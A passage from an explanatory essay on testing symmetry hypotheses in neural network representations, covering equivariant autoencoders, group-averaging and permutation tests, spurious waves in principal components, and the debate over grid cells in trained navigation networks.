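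The next table shows how well the matrix M predicts the activations after rotation. The baseline assumes that the activations stay the same. The last column, which we can calculate from the other two, gives the share of the baseline's error that M removes.

| Pictures and network | R² with learned matrix | R² doing nothing | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, small convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
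| Simple shapes, fully connected network | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Simple shapes, vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The R² values in the last three rows are high mainly because the activations barely change when the picture is rotated. For the galaxy and blood-cell networks, a linear map accounts for less than half of the change that does occur. The method's assumption therefore holds very well for the two small networks, which Erdogan and Lucic trained on rotated shapes, but only partly for the networks that scientists might want to interpret.

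### Better probes, worse reconstructions

Erdogan and Lucic judged the features by how well a classifier could use them to answer questions about the pictures. For the simple shapes, they asked 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes were present, where they were and which way they faced. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both false alarms and missed cases. The next table compares the best equivariant autoencoder with the best ordinary or "archetypal" one. Archetypal autoencoders build features from averages of activations. In these tests, each autoencoder used eight active features, and the classifier used up to 16.

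| Question | Symmetries | Equivariant | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | Rotations | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | Rotations | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Is this shape present? | Rotations and flips | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | Rotations and flips | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Is it present in this position? | Rotations and flips | 0.60 | 0.64 |

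The largest gain is for orientation, but part of it may come from the set-up, because choosing the power of M requires knowing how far the picture has turned. An ordinary autoencoder has to infer this from the activations.

The galaxy and blood-cell tests don't have this problem, because the classifiers used only the strengths zᵢ and the correct labels don't depend on orientation. Classifiers that used the equivariant features were again more accurate than those that used features from the other autoencoders. For galaxies, they were as accurate as a classifier that used the network's activations directly. Classifiers that use activations directly often do better than those that use any autoencoder's features, so these results are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that classifying the pictures requires one.

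Ordinary autoencoders generally reconstructed the galaxy and blood-cell activations more accurately, even though their features were less useful. Erdogan and Lucic also tested artificial data where they knew the true features. The equivariant version again had worse reconstructions but recovered the true features better, especially when there were more features than dimensions. The researchers suggest that an ordinary autoencoder can lower its error with features that match nothing real but help to rebuild many different inputs. They generated these data to obey their model exactly, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not that real networks satisfy that assumption.

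The advantage in classification was larger for the small convolutional network than for the vision transformer, whose activations change much less under rotation. This makes sense, since modelling a change helps less when the change is small. But the two networks also differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the rotations and flips in advance and trained the autoencoder to respect them. The features' success shows that the choice was useful for these pictures, but it isn't independent evidence that the networks organise their own features that way, nor does it identify a previously unknown group.

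An accurate classifier also doesn't show that the network itself uses the features. For the simple shapes, Erdogan and Lucic put the reconstructed activations back into the two small networks, and the equivariant version usually damaged the output less than the alternatives. For galaxies and blood cells, they report only classification and reconstruction results. One could test the matrix M on these images as Lenc and Vedaldi tested theirs, by applying it to the activations for an upright galaxy and checking whether the later layers respond as they do to a rotated one.

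## Testing a symmetry hypothesis when the symmetry is approximate or unknown

Erdogan and Lucic could choose their group in advance because the rotations of a picture are well known. For words, the group is a guess, and real statistics obey it only roughly. Researchers therefore need to measure how well a proposed symmetry fits and rule out other reasons for a good fit. The methods from the earlier cases combine into one procedure:

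1. Average a similarity matrix over the proposed group, and measure how much of the original pattern survives.
2. Repeat this with shuffled labels to get a permutation null.
3. Compare rival groups on data left out of the fitting, and count each one's free parameters.
4. Change the activations in a way for which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different outputs.

### Averaging over the group

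The averaging test that Storan and colleagues used on Bach's chords replaces each entry of a similarity matrix M with its average over the proposed group G:

(1/|G|) × Σ M(g·x, g·y), summed over every g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations. As before, R² is the share of the variation in M that survives.

Suppose the similarity between summer and autumn in the four-seasons example is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The other neighbouring pairs stay at 0.5 and the opposite pairs at 0.2. Shifting the calendar moves each neighbouring pair to the next, so averaging over all shifts gives all four pairs (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.45. Opposite pairs stay at 0.2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.113 for the six original similarities and 0.083 for the averaged ones. R² is the second sum divided by the first, which is 0.74.

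Subtracting the averages from the original values shows where the symmetry fails. The difference is −0.15 for summer and autumn and +0.05 for each of the other neighbouring pairs.

Storan and colleagues got an R² of 0.87 for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia, after removing most uses of the verb "may". Of the word's 19,115 occurrences, they kept only the 3,129 next to a number or another month. This filter raised the average cosine between the predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. The filter is reasonable because the verb has nothing to do with the calendar. But keeping "may" when it is next to another month also increases how often May appears with other months, so the filter could affect the statistics it is meant to clean.

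### Shuffled labels

Four seasons can go around a circle in only three orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction. This table shows how well each order fits the matrix with the broken entry.

| Order around the circle | R², different seasons only | R², including the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Winter, spring, autumn, summer | 0.47 | 0.92 |
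| Winter, summer, spring, autumn | 0.03 | 0.85 |

A high R² means little without a baseline, as the last column shows. Any circular order of the seasons reproduces the four diagonal entries, where each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, and those entries make up most of the variation. The formula that Storan and colleagues used for chords also includes the diagonal.

The calendar order fits best, but a third of all shuffles reproduce it, so a permutation test on four items can't give a p-value (the share of shuffles that score at least as well) below 0.33. Seven weekdays have 360 circular orders, and twelve months have almost 20 million, so the test can give much lower p-values for them.

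For longer lists, shuffling destroys every pattern in the matrix at once, so a matrix may score higher than its shuffled versions only because neighbours resemble each other. Suppose twelve items lie on a line and only immediate neighbours are similar. The matrix differs from that of a circle only in lacking the similarity between the first and last items. Averaging it over the twelve shifts of a circle gives an R² of 0.90 without the diagonal, even though the items don't form a circle. If similarity instead falls steadily with distance along the whole line, R² is only 0.30.

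The 0.87 for the months is therefore not enough to show that they form a circle. One also has to check whether December is about as close to January as other neighbouring months are to each other. The eigenvalues help too, because waves on a circle come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, unlike waves on a line. The four largest eigenvalues for the months were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, which form roughly two pairs. The median angle between consecutive months was 31° in the first plane and 66° in the second, close to the predicted 30° and 60°.

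### Rival groups

We can't use R² to choose between a group and a larger group that contains it, because extra transformations never raise the score, and assuming no symmetry gives a perfect score of 1. Held-out data make the comparison fairer, since a hypothesis with many free parameters also fits chance patterns in the sample.

For Bach's chords, transposition and inversion together scored 0.822. If the matrix had no pattern, fitting their 19 averages to its 300 separate entries would give an R² of only about 18/299 = 0.06. Loosening the hypothesis by dropping inversion hardly improved the score. Storan and colleagues also tightened it by allowing only two different associations between major and minor triads instead of twelve, which reduced the number of parameters from 19 to 9 and the score to 0.435. Comparing a hypothesis with slightly looser and tighter ones shows how much symmetry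 the data support.

They also changed the maximum distance at which two chords counted as occurring together. The angles between chords stayed largely the same, but the eigenvalues changed noticeably, as the theory predicts.

### Waves that principal components always find

The main source of false positives is that the principal components of almost any smoothly varying data look like sine waves. In genetics, principal component maps of human variation show such waves whenever people who live near each other are more closely related than people who live far apart, even without a large migration. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and others had interpreted the gradients and waves in these maps as traces of particular migrations. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) introduces models that estimate the effect of distance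 separately, so that researchers can look for other patterns in what remains.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, produce oscillating principal components. Very different datasets can have similar components, so researchers can't tell from the components alone what produced the data.

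A random walk is an extreme example. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that for a long random walk in a space with many dimensions, plotting any two principal components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, like the curves for historical years.

This is because the squared distance between two points on the walk is, on average, proportional to the number of steps between them, so it depends only on the interval, as it does for evenly spaced years. For a long walk, the components are cosine waves with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on, and the first three account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. If the first component is x = cos θ, the second is cos 2θ = 2x² − 1, a parabola in x. We should therefore expect a process with no structure beyond its smoothness to produce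 an arch in a plot of the first two components.

Closed loops can arise just as easily. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but the timing varies slightly. A neuron whose response is shifted by a small time τ has the activity

a·z(t + τ) ≈ a·z(t) + aτ·z′(t).

The first component is then the bell curve z, and the second is its slope z′. The slope is positive while the response rises and negative while it falls, so plotting z′ against z gives a loop. The loop appears even though nothing in the brain rotates and the neurons share a single signal.

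The choice of shuffle matters here too. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* re-examines recordings in which the components rotate over time. The rotations remained when the experimental conditions were shuffled separately for each neuron, so they don't depend on how neurons respond together to particular conditions. This shuffle keeps each neuron's smooth response over time. Scrambling the time points would probably have destroyed the rotations, making those in the original data look significant. Shuffling the month names is like scrambling the time points.

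Like the ring of months, the waves come from similarity that falls off smoothly with distance, not from errors in the calculation. So a circle or arch is good evidence that the data vary smoothly, but weak evidence that a network has a mechanism for rotating.

### Testing the numbers instead of the shape

A theory can still make risky predictions about these waves if it gives their sizes and frequencies. Karkada and colleagues derive both from how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time. This table compares their formula for years, with decay parameter s = 1, to a random walk.

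| | Random walk | Years, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in the first wave | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Cycles in the second wave | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Cycles in the third wave | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Variance of first wave ÷ second | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Variance of first wave ÷ third | 9.0 | 4.9 |

Both would look like an arch in a plot, but the numbers differ. The random walk is the limit of the formula for very large s. Once researchers have fitted s to the text, they can't adjust the waves individually, so each further wave is a test. The predicted rate at which linear probes improve is another test, and that prediction held for the years.

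The test is most informative when the prediction and the measurement come from different sources, such as a body of text and a language model's activations, rather than from a single matrix, as with Bach's chords. Predicting structure that nobody has looked for, such as the faster-varying spherical harmonics in the sky activations, is also a stronger test than explaining a known shape.

Even if the sizes and frequencies match perfectly, the network may not use the waves. Showing that it does requires the fourth step, with an intervention that separates the rival explanations, such as the patching between month questions and plain sums in Llama-3.1-8B.

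### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Each one fires at many places in a room that together form a triangular lattice. Adding three waves at 60° to one another produces such a lattice, which makes grid cells a natural subject for a theory based on Fourier modes.

Several teams trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to track their position from their own velocity, a task called path integration. They reported that some units behaved like grid cells. In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered an explanation based on the mathematics of pattern formation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. If no place in the room is special, the similarity between the correct outputs at two places depends only on the displacement between them, so the eigenvectors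 of the similarity matrix are waves. Training favours the waves with the largest eigenvalues, and requiring firing rates to be non-negative favours combining those waves into a triangular lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how reliably this happens by training over 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm. Few had grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the test and concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

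Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the network's output encoded position. They didn't appear when the output was coordinates, or when each output unit had a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response around its own place. They appeared when the response was a "difference of softmaxes", which subtracts a broad bell from a narrow one, so that each output unit is suppressed in a ring around its place.

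We can calculate the eigenvalues to see why. In this table, the broad bell is twice as wide as the narrow one, and the two have either the same height or the same total. A difference of softmaxes gives them the same total.

| Wavelength, in widths of the narrow bell | One bell | Difference, same height | Difference, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 12.6 | 0.78 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
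| 6.3 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 4.2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A particular wavelength stands out only in the last column. The peak is at about 6.5 times the width of the bells, so doubling that width doubles the spacing of the lattice. All three formats have the same translation symmetry, so, as with the seasons, the symmetry explains the waves, but something else determines which of them are large.

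The calculation agrees with several findings by Schaeffer and colleagues. The spacing of the grids increased with the width of the bells, which the researchers chose, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Bells of the same height produced no grids. Some earlier papers described using bells of the same height, but their code used the softmax version.

Other findings count against the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues tried many other differences of Gaussians in the range where the theory predicts lattices. Only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the networks with softmaxes, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not. Almost every network also had a single grid spacing, while the brain has several, each roughly 1.4 times the next smaller one.

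Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), defended and extended their account that networks trained on path integration with non-negative firing develop grid cells. They reported that the trained networks fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), repeated that grid-like units almost never appear unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

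Both sides have produced grid-like units with the softmax format, so they disagree mainly about what this explains. Schaeffer and colleagues are more convincing on the narrower point that path integration isn't enough. They add that real place cells, which the output units are supposed to imitate, vary in size and shape and lack the ring of suppression. Their results don't rule out every explanation based on navigation, since some models that combine path integration with a requirement for efficient coding do form lattices, and a nonlinear version of that requirement can produce several spacings.

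Karkada and colleagues suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position would create Fourier representations in both shallow and deep networks. Counting grid-like units in the experiments doesn't settle this claim, because Fourier modes could be spread across many units, as rotations are in image networks, without any single unit showing a lattice.

### When nobody has guessed the group

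The averaging test needs a proposed group. To find one, we could try every relabelling of the words and keep those that leave the similarity matrix unchanged. For the original matrix of the seasons, we would keep 8 of the 24 relabellings: the four shifts and the four reflections that reverse the order. The reflections appear because the similarity of x to y is the same as that of y to x, so we can't tell from these statistics which way the calendar runs.

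When the similarity between summer and autumn is 0.3, only two relabellings leave the similarity matrix exactly unchanged. One bad entry is enough to make an exact search miss the cycle. Allowing some error would recover it, but twelve months can be relabelled in 479 million ways. A search that large can find good fits by chance, so the best fit would need to be tested on new data.

For continuous symmetries, we can search for a very small transformation instead. Moving an input from x to x + tAx, where t is tiny and A is a matrix, leaves the output of a function f unchanged if

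∇f(x)·Ax = 0,

where ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. The Lie derivative tests a condition like this one for a known transformation. If A is unknown, every example gives one linear equation for its entries. Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre. The point (1, 0) requires a₁₁ = 0, the point (0, 1) requires a₂₂ = 0, and the point (1, 1) then requires a₁₂ = −a₂₁. Apart from its size and direction, the only solution is a rotation.

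This search is hard to apply to a large language model. There are no small steps between words such as January and February, so the search has to use activations instead. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the matrix A would have 5.3 million entries. If the activations for a concept occupy only a few of those dimensions, many different matrices would satisfy all the equations, so the right subspace has to be found first. Marchetti and colleagues read a group from the weights of a network trained to be invariant to it, not from a large pretrained model.

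Searching for shapes has worked better on pretrained models than searching for groups. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by clustering sparse features. Another method is to list candidate shapes, calculate the distances each implies, and compare them with the distances between activations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this method to distinguish a sphere from a flat map in much larger models. The comparison can only rank the shapes on the list, and the best match may fail outside the tested range, as the ideal helix for character counts did beyond 150.

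Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of shapes, but they tend to divide a curve into overlapping pieces, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers then have to work out which features belong together.

Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models also have curves for colour, temperature and age. These would be useful tests because the concepts probably have different symmetries. Hues wrap around, so their waves should come in pairs with nearly equal eigenvalues. Temperature and age don't wrap around, so their waves should resemble those of the years.
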